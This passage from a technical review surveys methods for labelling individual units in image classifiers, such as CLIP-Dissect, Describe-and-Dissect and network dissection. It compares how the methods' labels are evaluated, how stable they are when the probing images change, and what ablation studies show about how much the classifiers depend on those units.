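The meaning of "best match" in the third step turned out to matter a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng settled on a softened version of MILAN's formula,

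sim(t, k) = Σᵢ log(1 + wᵢ(p(t | xᵢ) − 1)) − λ log p(t),

where p(t | xᵢ) is the probability that CLIP assigns to word t for image xᵢ, and p(t) is an estimate of how well the word fits the units of that layer in general. The weight wᵢ expresses how confidently the image belongs among the examples of unit k. An image with weight 0 contributes log 1, which is nothing, and one with weight 1 contributes log p(t | xᵢ). In practice the weight falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all the rest. So CLIP-Dissect, too, ignores most of what a unit does.

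The main test of CLIP-Dissect uses output units, because their correct labels are known. For example, the output unit for the class "sea lion" should respond to sea lions. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the 1,000 class names as candidate labels and ImageNet photographs as probing images, CLIP-Dissect gave 95.0% of output units exactly the right name. With plain cosine similarity in place of the formula above, the figure was 15.9%.

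These are the easiest conditions, since the list of possible labels includes the right answer and the images show the right things. Accuracy was 70.5% with Broden images and 46.2% with CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 everyday categories. Network dissection can't be tested this way because Broden lacks most ImageNet classes. Broden does include 267 of the 365 Places365 class names, so both methods could be tested on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Using Broden's images and concepts, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the output units correctly and network dissection 44%, even though only network dissection used the outlines.

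CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet with its images as probes, CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It recognised two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably the unit and CLIP respond to the same faint resemblances. A label can therefore name something that none of the probing images show, in which case those images can't be used to check it directly.

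It is unclear how far the 95% carries over to hidden units. Training pushes each output unit to match one name, but hidden units have no such target and may not match any word. In a separate check of 500 randomly chosen units, Oikarinen and Weng found the description a good match for 65.5%. Averaging the activation map also discards where the unit fired, which makes small local patterns harder to label. The method also can't do better than CLIP on unusual material such as astronomical images.

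CLIP-Dissect is probably popular partly because it is fast. On the same hardware, it labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in just under 4 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN, more than 4 hours for network dissection and more than 14 hours for Compositional Explanations.

### Captions combined by a language model

CLIP-Dissect still picks labels from a list, usually of single words. Bai and colleagues' Describe-and-Dissect chains together existing models to produce full descriptions. Unlike MILAN, it doesn't require training a new model on human annotations.

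The method first crops the regions that a unit responds to and adds the crops to the probing images, so that small details also appear in separate images. An image captioner, BLIP, describes the images that activate the unit most. From these captions, a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, generates five descriptions of what they have in common. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, then produces ten images for each description, and the network under study processes them. The method selects the description whose generated images activate the unit most, with some weight on how closely they resemble the unit's top images.

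Generating new pictures is a good idea because it tests the label before anyone uses it. If the photographs that most activate a "boat" unit all show water too, a few generated pictures of empty lakes can show whether the unit responds to boats or to water. But the measured benefit was small. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave the labels an average of 3.97 with this step and 3.84 without it.

In the main crowd study, raters saw the ten images that most activated a unit and rated labels from four methods. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average ratings were 4.15 for Describe-and-Dissect, 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect, 3.21 for MILAN and 3.14 for network dissection. Raters picked the Describe-and-Dissect label as the best 51% of the time. The results were nearly the same for a ResNet-18 trained on Places365.

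The results on output units are less favourable to Bai and colleagues' method. They measured how similar each description was in meaning to the true class name, and reported 0.459 for their method and 0.279 for MILAN. They left out CLIP-Dissect, arguing that its word list might contain the answer. But Oikarinen and Weng had already reported 0.526 for CLIP-Dissect using the 20,000 most common English words. The two tests appear to be the same, since MILAN's score is identical in both papers. A list of common words does contain some class names, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but these results give no reason to think that the longer descriptions are more accurate.

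### Which measures catch a wrong label?

The crowd study and the output units give conflicting results about which method is better. One explanation is that the crowd study was too weak a test, because it showed raters only a unit's top images, as did the 2017 check of network dissection's labels.

IoU passed the tests in which Oikarinen and colleagues damaged good labels, and the same tests show which other measures would miss a bad label. The table gives the share of real units for which each score fell, as it should, after they deleted half of a label's positive cases or added as many false ones as there were true ones.

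| Measure | Score fell after deletions | Score fell after false additions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the unit's active images that show the concept | 98.7% | 0% |
| Share of the concept's images that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Chance that a concept image activates the unit more than another image does | 52.8% | 100% |
| Difference in mean activation with and without the concept | 59.8% | 99.3% |
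| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

A measure passed if the score fell for more than 90% of units in both tests, and also in simulations with ideal units. Only IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score (closely related to IoU) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) passed.

Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit fires on ten of 10,000 images, and those ten are the only ones that show a lizard. The label "lizard" then fits the unit perfectly. If ten more images are mistakenly labelled "lizard", accuracy drops only from 100% to 99.9%, because the label still matches the unit's behaviour on the other 9,990 images, while IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. Nearly all the measures detect false additions when a concept appears in more than a tenth of the images, but few concepts are that common.

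The researchers also tested how well each measure ranks correct labels above wrong ones, using units whose correct labels are known, mostly output units. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and IoU 0.81. Measuring the share of a unit's activating images that show the concept scored only 0.67. Correlation probably does better than IoU because it uses the full activation values instead of a yes-or-no mask. A drawback of cosine similarity is that it depends strongly on a unit's average activation.

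These results weaken much of the evidence for the labelling methods, because a rating based only on top images, such as the 4.15 for Describe-and-Dissect, can't show whether a label is too general.

Tests with generated pictures err in the other direction, favouring labels that are too narrow. The benchmark *CoSy* uses an image generator to draw the proposed concept, then compares the unit's response to those pictures with its response to ordinary photographs. One score measures how often a generated picture activates the unit more than a random photograph does, and the other measures how much stronger the average response is. Both scores fail a test that removes half of what a label covers. For example, a unit that responds to all cats will score well with the label "black cat", since every generated black cat activates it. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this bias is hard to avoid in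 this kind of test, because nobody has checked which of the ordinary photographs also contain the concept. The image-generation step in Describe-and-Dissect probably has the same bias.

*LINE* (2026), an iterative labelling method that uses a language model, describes the CoSy benchmark's procedure and notes that it generates its own concept images in a similar way. Because both rely on generated images, a good CoSy score for such a method would be weak evidence of how accurate its labels are on real photographs.

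### How often does a unit fire without its concept?

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, directly counted false alarms, the cases where a unit fires without its labelled concept. They trained a ResNet50V2 to classify scenes and labelled the 64 units of its last hidden layer with Concept Induction, a method that searches about two million categories derived from Wikipedia. Then they collected images from Google for each label and recorded how often each unit fired with and without its concept. They counted a unit as firing when its activation passed a percentage of the highest activation they had recorded for it.

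| Unit and label | Fires on images with the concept | Fires on images without it | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62, buffet | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| 0, building | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| 43, central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| 22, skyscraper | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

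(The last three columns also refer to images without the concept.)

The label for unit 43 is nearly useless if any activation counts as firing, because the unit fires on 95.5% of images with a central reservation and 85.0% of those without one. At high activations, there are almost no false alarms. Labels describe a unit's strongest responses much better than its weaker ones, which fits the results of varying the threshold in the original network dissection work.

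Dalal and colleagues mistakenly infer that when unit 62 exceeds 20% of its maximum, the label "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. The 12.4% is the share of images without a buffet that activate the unit this strongly. The share of these activations that are false can be much higher, because most images don't show a buffet. Suppose that one image in 100 does. Among 10,000 images, the unit would exceed the threshold on at most 84 of the 100 images with a buffet and about 1,225 of the 9,900 without one, so at least 93% of these activations would be false alarms.

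The rates also vary with the source of the images. On photographs from ADE20K, which the network was trained on, unit 62 passed the 20% threshold on 25.8% of images without a buffet, twice the rate on Google images. For most of the concepts the researchers list, though, the rates were lower on ADE20K. They tested 132 combinations of concept and threshold and count 72 as confirmed. A further test gave a very small p-value, but it adds little evidence because they ran it only on concepts that had already passed.

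Requiring several units to fire together also reduces false alarms, though for skyscrapers a 40% threshold on unit 22 alone reduces them more. Unit 22 fires on 54.9% of images without a skyscraper, units 22 and 63 both fire on 36.4%, and four skyscraper units all fire on 13.1%. However, all four also fire on fewer of the images that do contain a skyscraper, 80.6%. Dalal and colleagues expected something like this, because a network may well spread information over groups of units.

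These figures come from one labelling method applied to one small layer, and units in convolutional layers may behave differently. However, attempts to describe the weak, unspecific activity below a unit's strongest responses show that it occurs in other layers too.

### Weaker activations and polysemantic units

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) addressed the weaker activations by dividing a unit's activation range into parts and finding a separate formula for each. The standard version uses five ranges with up to three concepts each. The explanations are fuller but much harder to read, since a single unit can have up to 15 concepts.

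Linear Explanations, a 2024 method by the two inventors of CLIP-Dissect, describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". It chooses the concepts and weights to predict the unit's activation on all images, not only those that activate it most. To determine which concepts each image shows, it uses either the dataset's class labels or SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

A weighted sum also suits polysemantic units, for which a single name is too narrow. If a unit fires on cats and on car windows, the label "cat" is correct but incomplete. A test on the top images may still confirm it, because the cats may produce the strongest activations. Anyone who deletes this "cat" unit also removes a car-window detector. In Oikarinen and colleagues' terms, the label is missing half its positive cases, a fault that several popular measures fail to detect.

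The 2020 estimate that 31% of sampled units were polysemantic depended on human judgement. A less subjective clue is how much a description improves when it can include more than one concept. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the correlation between the activations that a description predicts and the real ones. For a late layer of a ResNet-50, Linear Explanations based on class labels reached 0.18 with one concept per unit and 0.29 with an average of 4.4. For a late layer of a transformer, ViT-B-16, the method reached 0.27 with one concept and 0.32 with an average of two. Limiting descriptions to one concept therefore lowers the correlation more on the ResNet. One name is often not enough to describe a unit, but this doesn't prove that the ResNet's units are polysemantic, since "dog" and "wolf" would also count as two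 concepts.

More recent work tries to make the labels more precise by also showing what a unit does not respond to. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds contrasting examples to the images from which a vision-language model writes the label. It applies this method to ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 units, to a skin-lesion task, and to features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large set. In principle this addresses the right weakness, because a set of top images contains no contrasting examples.

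### Do the labels survive a change of images?

A label also depends on the probing images, and small changes to them can alter it. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to the probing images without changing the network. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is practically invisible.

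The headline result, that up to 28% of units received a different label, is for MILAN. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365, network dissection changed its label for only about 6% of units at this level of noise. At a standard deviation of 0.05, MILAN changed its label for 42% of units and network dissection for 18%. Much of the effect depends on the kind of noise. When every pixel value moved up or down by a fixed amount, network dissection also changed its label for 42% of units at the 0.05 level. Labels for units in earlier layers were far more stable.

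A changed label can still be correct. The researchers counted a MILAN description as changed if its BERTScore with the original fell to 0.642 or below, a cut-off they chose after reading 500 pairs. By this rule, a switch from "plants" to "green grass" counts as a change. For network dissection, any new concept counts, even a near-synonym. The percentages therefore overstate how many labels became wrong, but they do show how many were chosen only narrowly over an alternative.

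Deliberate changes do much more damage. Srivastava and colleagues adapted the technique behind adversarial images. For each probing image x they look for a small change δ that minimises

ā_source(x + δ) − ā_target(x + δ),

where ā_source is the unit's average activation on the pixels of its present concept and ā_target is its average activation on the pixels of the concept they want it to have instead. No pixel value may change by more than a limit ε. With ε = 3/255 they turned a "bus" unit into a "bed" unit by altering 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images. Its new label had an IoU of 0.17, which would normally count as very convincing.

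Altering fewer than 10% of the probing images, with a perturbation of ε = 4/255, changed network dissection's labels for 96% of the units tested in the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16. Attempts to make it assign a chosen concept succeeded 49% of the time. Labels for objects, parts, scenes and materials were easier to change than those for colours and textures. The attacker must control the probing images, so the attack threatens an auditor who accepts images from the network's developer, but not a developer who uses their own. Checking the network's accuracy on the images would be unlikely to reveal the attack, since the altered images in a similar attack on MILAN lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

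*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a fairly simple remedy for accidental instability, which is to label each unit many times on resampled versions of the probing dataset and report a set of concepts instead of a single label. The set has a guaranteed probability of containing the right concept. The paper also derives limits on how far a score such as IoU, measured on a finite sample of images, can differ from its true value. A unit with a large set of possible labels is a poor candidate for deletion or retraining. Resampling would not expose deliberate tampering, because the altered images would appear in the resamples too.

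### Which methods do best now?

The crowd study of 2025 is the best comparison so far, because it measures correlation over a unit's whole range of activations. Raters marked which images from that range showed the proposed concept. Marking every image would have been far too expensive, so the researchers sampled more heavily where a unit's activation was high and the concept was likely to be present, then corrected for the uneven sampling. They also allowed for mistakes by the raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time. These two steps cut the cost about 150-fold, to 72 cents per label.

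They first scored all the methods automatically, with SigLIP in place of people, and then had people assess the five best on 100 units from each of two networks trained on ImageNet. The five include INVERT, which builds its labels from the class names of a dataset, and MAIA, a language-model agent that generates and edits images to test its guesses. The table gives the average correlation when each method is limited to one concept or description per unit.

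| Method | ResNet-50, automatic | ViT-B-16, automatic | ResNet-50, people | ViT-B-16, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| Network dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 | not tested | not tested |
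| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 | not tested | not tested |

Linear Explanations ranks first in every column, and CLIP-Dissect ranks second on average. Raters who saw only top images clearly preferred Describe-and-Dissect, but when people judge the whole range, it ranks second on the ResNet and last of the five methods on the transformer. The researchers suspect that methods built on language models write overly specific descriptions because they work from the top images, and that the quality of these descriptions varies more from unit to unit.

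The lead of Linear Explanations is less secure than the ranking suggests. In the automatic test, SigLIP provided both the information the method used and the scores. The version that learns from class labels instead scored 0.179 on the ResNet, slightly below CLIP-Dissect, although its 0.270 on the transformer still beat every other method. In the human test, Linear Explanations led the runner-up by only a little more than one standard error on each network, assuming the two scores are independent. The researchers who ran the study include inventors of Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. Two of these methods had the highest averages, but the third came last on the transformer, so the results did not favour all three.

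Network dissection performed poorly partly because of the networks chosen. Units in the late layers of an ImageNet classifier often respond to particular kinds of animal, for which Broden has no labels. The transformer units also output a single number instead of a map, so the researchers had to fill a map with copies of that number before network dissection could use it. They accept that the method might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on Places365, which most of the work on its labels used.

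All the numbers are low, which matters more to anyone who wants to act on units. At a correlation of 0.18, the best single label accounts for about 3% of the variation in a unit's activation. That figure understates how good the labels are, because raters make errors and a yes-or-no concept can't exactly match a graded activation. Even so, the best available label leaves most of a unit's behaviour undescribed.

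## Does the classifier depend on the units that dissection finds?

In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested whether a classifier relies on its labelled units by switching off units in their VGG-16 scene classifier. They found that the network's ability to recognise any one kind of scene depends on a small set of units. Later experiments on other networks partly support this, but they also show that switching off a unit can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to its label.

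### Removing units from a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues ablated the 512 units of conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, one at a time and measured the balanced accuracy for each class. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of the class's images that the network recognises and the share of other images that it rejects. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced this accuracy on training images, then removed groups of units and tested the network on held-out images. Using separate images for ranking and testing prevents a unit from seeming important because of a quirk in the test images.

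| Units left in conv5_3 | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Balanced accuracy understates the damage from removing units, because a network that never labels an image "ski resort" still scores 50%. If false alarms are rare, the intact network's balanced accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63 of 100 ski resorts. It recognises about 28 without the four most important units and about seven without the 20 most important.

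The other classes follow the same pattern. When the researchers removed the 20 units most important to each class, balanced accuracy for that class fell to 53.0% on average. When they kept only those 20, it fell by only 3.6 percentage points on average. Even one unit can matter a great deal to a few classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) responded to a claim that highly selective units matter little for overall accuracy. It found that removing a single unit lowered accuracy by more than 10% for bedrooms and youth hostels, where detecting beds is important.

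The damage from removing the 20 units is concentrated on ski resorts but extends to other classes. Overall accuracy falls from 53.3% to 52.6%, which means about 250 fewer correct answers on the validation set of 36,500 images. Each class has 100 images, so ski resorts can account for at most 100 of these losses. At least 150 or so must come from other classes, and other snow scenes are the obvious candidates.

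Removing the units least important to a class can raise accuracy on that class, probably because some of them raise the scores of competing classes. This doesn't improve the classifier as a whole, since a network with only the 20 ski-resort units gets almost every other scene wrong.

### Are the important units the ones with good labels?

Bau and colleagues chose units for their effect on a class and looked at the labels afterwards. The units chosen for ski resort had the labels snow, mountains, houses and trees, but this is weak evidence that labels and importance are linked, because almost any outdoor object could plausibly belong at a ski resort. A comparison across the whole layer gives stronger evidence. For each unit, the researchers counted the classes for which it was among the four most important. Units that were important to many classes matched concepts better, as measured by IoU,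 than units that were important to one class or none.

This makes sense if the network builds scenes out of shared objects, since a good tree detector helps it recognise parks, forests and ski resorts. With 365 classes and four top units for each, the average unit is in the top four for nearly three classes, and the best-labelled units tend to be there for more. Deleting a well-labelled unit is therefore likely to disturb several classes, which makes it harder to repair just one.

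A more direct test is to choose units for what they respond to and then remove them. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* did this with units that respond more to faces than to other things. The more strongly those units responded, the more silencing them impaired recognition, with a correlation of −0.61. The correlation was almost the same with a different rule for choosing the face units, and −0.54 when the researchers silenced only the top 1% in each layer. A unit's response is therefore a useful guide to its importance, though a correlation of −0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in impairment.

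*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) describes a smaller test that includes a random control. The researchers reconstructed the picture content carried by each unit for one photograph of a Birman cat, and ranked the units by how much of that content lay in the cat's tail. They then progressively removed units and ran the network on every test image of the breed. With 70% of the units gone, the average probability for the correct class was 0.61 when they removed the tail units first, 0.83 when they removed units at random, and 0.88 when they removed the tail units last. The tail units matter more than the others, but the test covers only one body part in one class, and the average probability for the correct class stayed above 0.5 even when the tail units were removed first.

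Hernandez and colleagues used the wording of MILAN's descriptions to choose which units to remove. They described every unit in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and scored each description in seven ways. Four scores counted nouns, verbs, adjectives and prepositions. The others measured the description's length, its grammatical complexity and how much its words differed in meaning. They removed units in order of each score, 2% at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss in five runs that removed units in random order.

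Accuracy fell much faster than in the random runs when Hernandez and colleagues started by removing units whose descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions. These units respond to attributes, such as "long, thin", or to spatial relations, such as the area above a line. Accuracy fell more slowly than in the random runs when they started with units whose descriptions combined very different things, such as dog faces and cupcakes. They conclude that the first kind of unit is relatively important and the second kind less so.

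Position in the network could explain part of this. Units described with adjectives are most common in the early layers, and units with very mixed descriptions are most common in the late ones. Every later layer depends on the early layers, so damage to early units may spread further, whatever they respond to. A random order doesn't control for this because it draws units from the whole network. Comparing adjective units only with other units in the same layer would separate the effect of position from the effect of what the units respond to.

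### Active units are not always influential

Strong activity doesn't guarantee influence on the class score. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured influence directly. In its simplest form, the contribution of unit j to a class score y is

contribution_j = h_j · ∂y/∂h_j,

where h_j is the unit's activation and the second factor is how much the score would change if the activation rose slightly. A very active unit contributes nothing if the score doesn't depend on it, and it contributes a negative amount if it lowers the score. For most of their work, the researchers used a more stable version, Integrated Gradients, in which the contributions add up to the score.

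One study computed the contributions of units in a ResNet-50 for 50,000 ImageNet images and used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of units that tend to contribute together. For each class, it picked the group whose contributions followed the class most closely, then either removed the group's main units or kept only those. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the units greatly reduced accuracy and left other classes largely unaffected. When only the chosen units were kept, the network could accurately classify only the target class.

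Melander and colleagues ran the test for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found much the same pattern as Bau and colleagues did in 2020, in a newer network and with a different way of choosing units. Choosing units by contribution worked better than choosing them by activation, because fewer units had to be removed to destroy the network's ability to recognise a class. Anyone who starts from activation-based labels will therefore probably miss some of the units that matter and remove some that don't. One weakness is that Melander and colleagues seem to have chosen and tested the units on the same set of images, whereas Bau and colleagues used separate sets.

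### Some classes are more localised than others

The 365-class averages could hide large differences between classes. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, looked for such differences in three small networks, each with three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The networks classified handwritten digits, Japanese characters and items of clothing, respectively. They removed a random half of the units in a layer, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the loss of accuracy for each class.

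Removing units from the digit network harmed recognition of 7 most and 3 least. For 2 and 7, the damage was concentrated in the last convolutional layer, while for 1, 8 and 9 it was spread more evenly over all three. Removing units from the first layer of the character network lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points for one character and by only 0.4 for another. The researchers also removed units one at a time and noted which class each removal affected most. In the clothing network, nearly three times as many units had their largest effect on trousers as on pullovers.

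Meyes and colleagues conclude that the network localises some classes more than others, but a small loss has at least two explanations. The network may use few units for the 3, or it may use many that can replace one another, as the researchers point out. An average over random removals also can't distinguish a class that depends entirely on a few units from one that depends a little on many. The variation between the 100 runs would be more informative, because the loss for the first kind of class would be close to zero in some runs and very large in others.

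The researchers also checked whether classes that are harder for the network to classify are more sensitive to damage. The correlations were positive in all three networks (0.26, 0.48 and 0.60), but with only ten classes each, none was statistically significant. The units that respond most selectively to a class did not coincide with the most active units or with those whose removal did the most damage. These experiments therefore give good reason to measure localisation separately for each class, but they don't provide a reliable way to predict it.

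### Lost information or false evidence?

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from setting a unit to zero into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the unit carried about the image. Spoofing is the effect of the replacement value, which can make the later layers treat the image as a different one or put them in a state that never occurred in training.

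To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with whichever constant does the least harm on average,

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the intact model's output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. In a small language model, GPT-2-small, this caused only 11.1% as much damage as zeroing did for the median component. Replacing the component's output with its average value did better than zero, but the best constant still caused only a third as much damage as the average.

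Li and Janson list the 2020 study among those that use zeros, but the 11.1% figure can't simply be applied to it. Zero is an ordinary value for a unit in VGG-16, and a snow unit should output zero when there is no snow. Zeroing that unit therefore affects the later layers in roughly the same way as a photograph of a ski resort without snow. This is still spoofing, because the absence of snow is evidence against a ski resort, whereas merely losing the information about snow would not be evidence either way. Zeroing 20 units at once can also produce combinations of activations that no photograph would.

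The test that keeps only 20 units partly answers this objection. Zeroing 492 units must produce a far stranger state than zeroing 20, yet balanced accuracy for ski resorts drops by only 3.7 points, so zeroing units does not in itself stop the network recognising the class. But the two changes may differ in size for a ski-resort image. Bau and colleagues report that the important units are mostly more active on images of their class, so each loses more activation when zeroed.

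A better control is a change of the same size in the same place, but unrelated to what the component computed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, ran this control on blocks, which are much larger components than units. They replaced a block's output x with its average x̄, which is the same as adding Δ = x̄ − x. For the control, they added the same numbers shuffled among the channels. If the real change does more harm than the shuffled one, the difference is due to the content of the block's output.

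The results depended on the network. In the transformers DeiT-Small and Swin-T, real removals lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 and 1.0 percentage points more than the control, respectively. In MambaVision-T, which combines attention with a different way of processing image patches, the average difference was almost zero, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016 points. Removing one of its blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, which leaves less room for a difference. But most of that drop came from disturbing the network at that position, and had little to do with what the block computed.

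Kousar and Zia didn't test single units or VGG-16, so their results don't contradict the ski-resort study. But they do show that a drop in accuracy alone can't establish that a component's content mattered. A shuffled control would be a fairly easy way to test whether the content of the 20 ski-resort units mattered.

### Units that cover for each other

Ablation can also make a useful unit look useless or a dispensable one look important. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) constructs simple networks with two copies of the same unit. If the next layer gives the second copy a weight of zero, removing that copy changes nothing. The copy could be a perfect snow detector, and dissection would correctly label it "snow", even though the classifier doesn't use it.

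In another construction, the two copies have large weights that nearly cancel out. Suppose a network has to pass on a unit's activation u with a weight of 1. It could use two copies with weights of 5 and −4, because 5u − 4u = u. Removing the first copy leaves −4u and removing the second leaves 5u, so both look vital. But the two copies carry the same information, and a network with a single copy and a weight of 1 would give identical answers.

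These are artificial cases, but Casper and colleagues also measured how many units they could remove from real networks without changing the answers. When they widened ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 networks trained on ImageNet, this number grew faster than the networks did. Many units in a wide layer may therefore show no effect when removed alone.

Studies of language models in 2026 examine how the rest of a network makes up for a loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually weakened the signal that four models use to judge whether a statement is true, instead of deleting it outright. They found that the contribution E of a later component roughly follows a straight line,

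E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The term "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative. These 52 partly cancel the signal even in the intact model. When the signal weakens, so does their opposition, and this makes up for part of the loss. An ablation then understates how much the deleted component was contributing.

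*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes removing the main components first and then testing the others, which reveals backups that had seemed unimportant. Kousar and Zia found a similar effect in image classifiers. Removing all the blocks of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone, far more than shuffled changes of the same size did.

The group results for ski resorts largely withstand this objection. If the other 492 units could fully replace the 20 that were removed, balanced accuracy wouldn't have fallen to 53.5%. The ranking of individual units is less reliable, because two units that can substitute for each other could both rank near the bottom. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that a unit plays no part in recognising a class.

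### Is it the snow that matters?

Even a well-controlled ablation tests the whole unit, including any responses that its label leaves out. A unit may also respond to the absence of a feature. *What is Missing?* (2026) inserted such features into images, including a coloured patch into an image from the class "malignant", and found that they inhibited the response. A label based on the unit's top images would miss this, because none of those images would show the patch.

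Changing the image instead of the network tests the concept more directly. *OCCAM* (2026) removes the part of an image that shows a concept and measures how far the predicted class's score falls. This can show that a classifier uses snow, but not which units are involved, because OCCAM treats the classifier as a black box. Removing part of an image can also produce an input unlike any in training, and zeroing a unit raises the same problem.

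The method *LINE* tests the link between a unit and its labelled concept by using an image generator to remove only the labelled object from a photograph, leaving the rest of the scene in place. Removing the object reduced the activation almost to zero for two units near the output of a ResNet-50, labelled "volcano" and "steam train". The generator sometimes fails to remove the object or leaves artefacts, so a failed test doesn't necessarily mean that the label is wrong. The test measures the unit's activation but not the classifier's decision.

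An experimenter could combine the two approaches by removing the snow from photographs of ski resorts, checking that both the snow unit's activation and the class score fall, and then restoring the unit's original activation. If the score recovered, that would be much better evidence that the classifier recognises ski resorts partly by their snow, and that this unit carries the information.

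## Does it help when single units carry single concepts?

A unit that detects only snow is convenient for anyone studying a classifier, because they can examine or switch off snow detection in one place. It may or may not help the classifier itself. A network with all its evidence for snow in one unit could be accurate and orderly, or it could be fragile, because it would lose all that evidence if the unit failed. The experiments on this question mostly measure how closely units follow classes, such as "ski resort", rather than concepts, such as "snow".

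### Class selectivity

Class selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to its preferred class than to the other classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, computed it as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. If a unit averages 6 on ski resorts and 2 on everything else, its selectivity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

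A good concept detector can have low class selectivity. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images used in many of these experiments, has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A perfect animal detector, equally active for all six animals and inactive for vehicles, would have a class selectivity of only 0.29, because five of the other nine classes also activate it. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for units that are selective for features rather than classes.

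### Do good networks depend less on single units?

Morcos and colleagues first compared networks that learn with networks that memorise. They shuffled some or all of the labels in a training set, so that a network could fit the shuffled ones only by memorising them. Then they set larger and larger random groups of units to zero and recorded how quickly accuracy on the training images fell. They did this with a fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. In all three cases, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer deletions. The researchers argue that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something the network uses.

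The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood deletions better than the five that did worst. In another 192 networks, trained with 96 different settings, resistance to deletion had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

These results are evidence against depending on a few units, but not against having units with clear meanings, since a network can have several such units for the same concept. The memorising networks were also more sensitive to random noise added to all their units at once, which is unrelated to whether concepts line up with single units.

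Morcos and colleagues tested the importance of selective units more directly by ablating units one at a time and comparing the damage with each unit's selectivity. In the digit network, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. They also found no evidence that selective units matter more in the ImageNet network. They suggest that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that explaining a network through them may be misleading.

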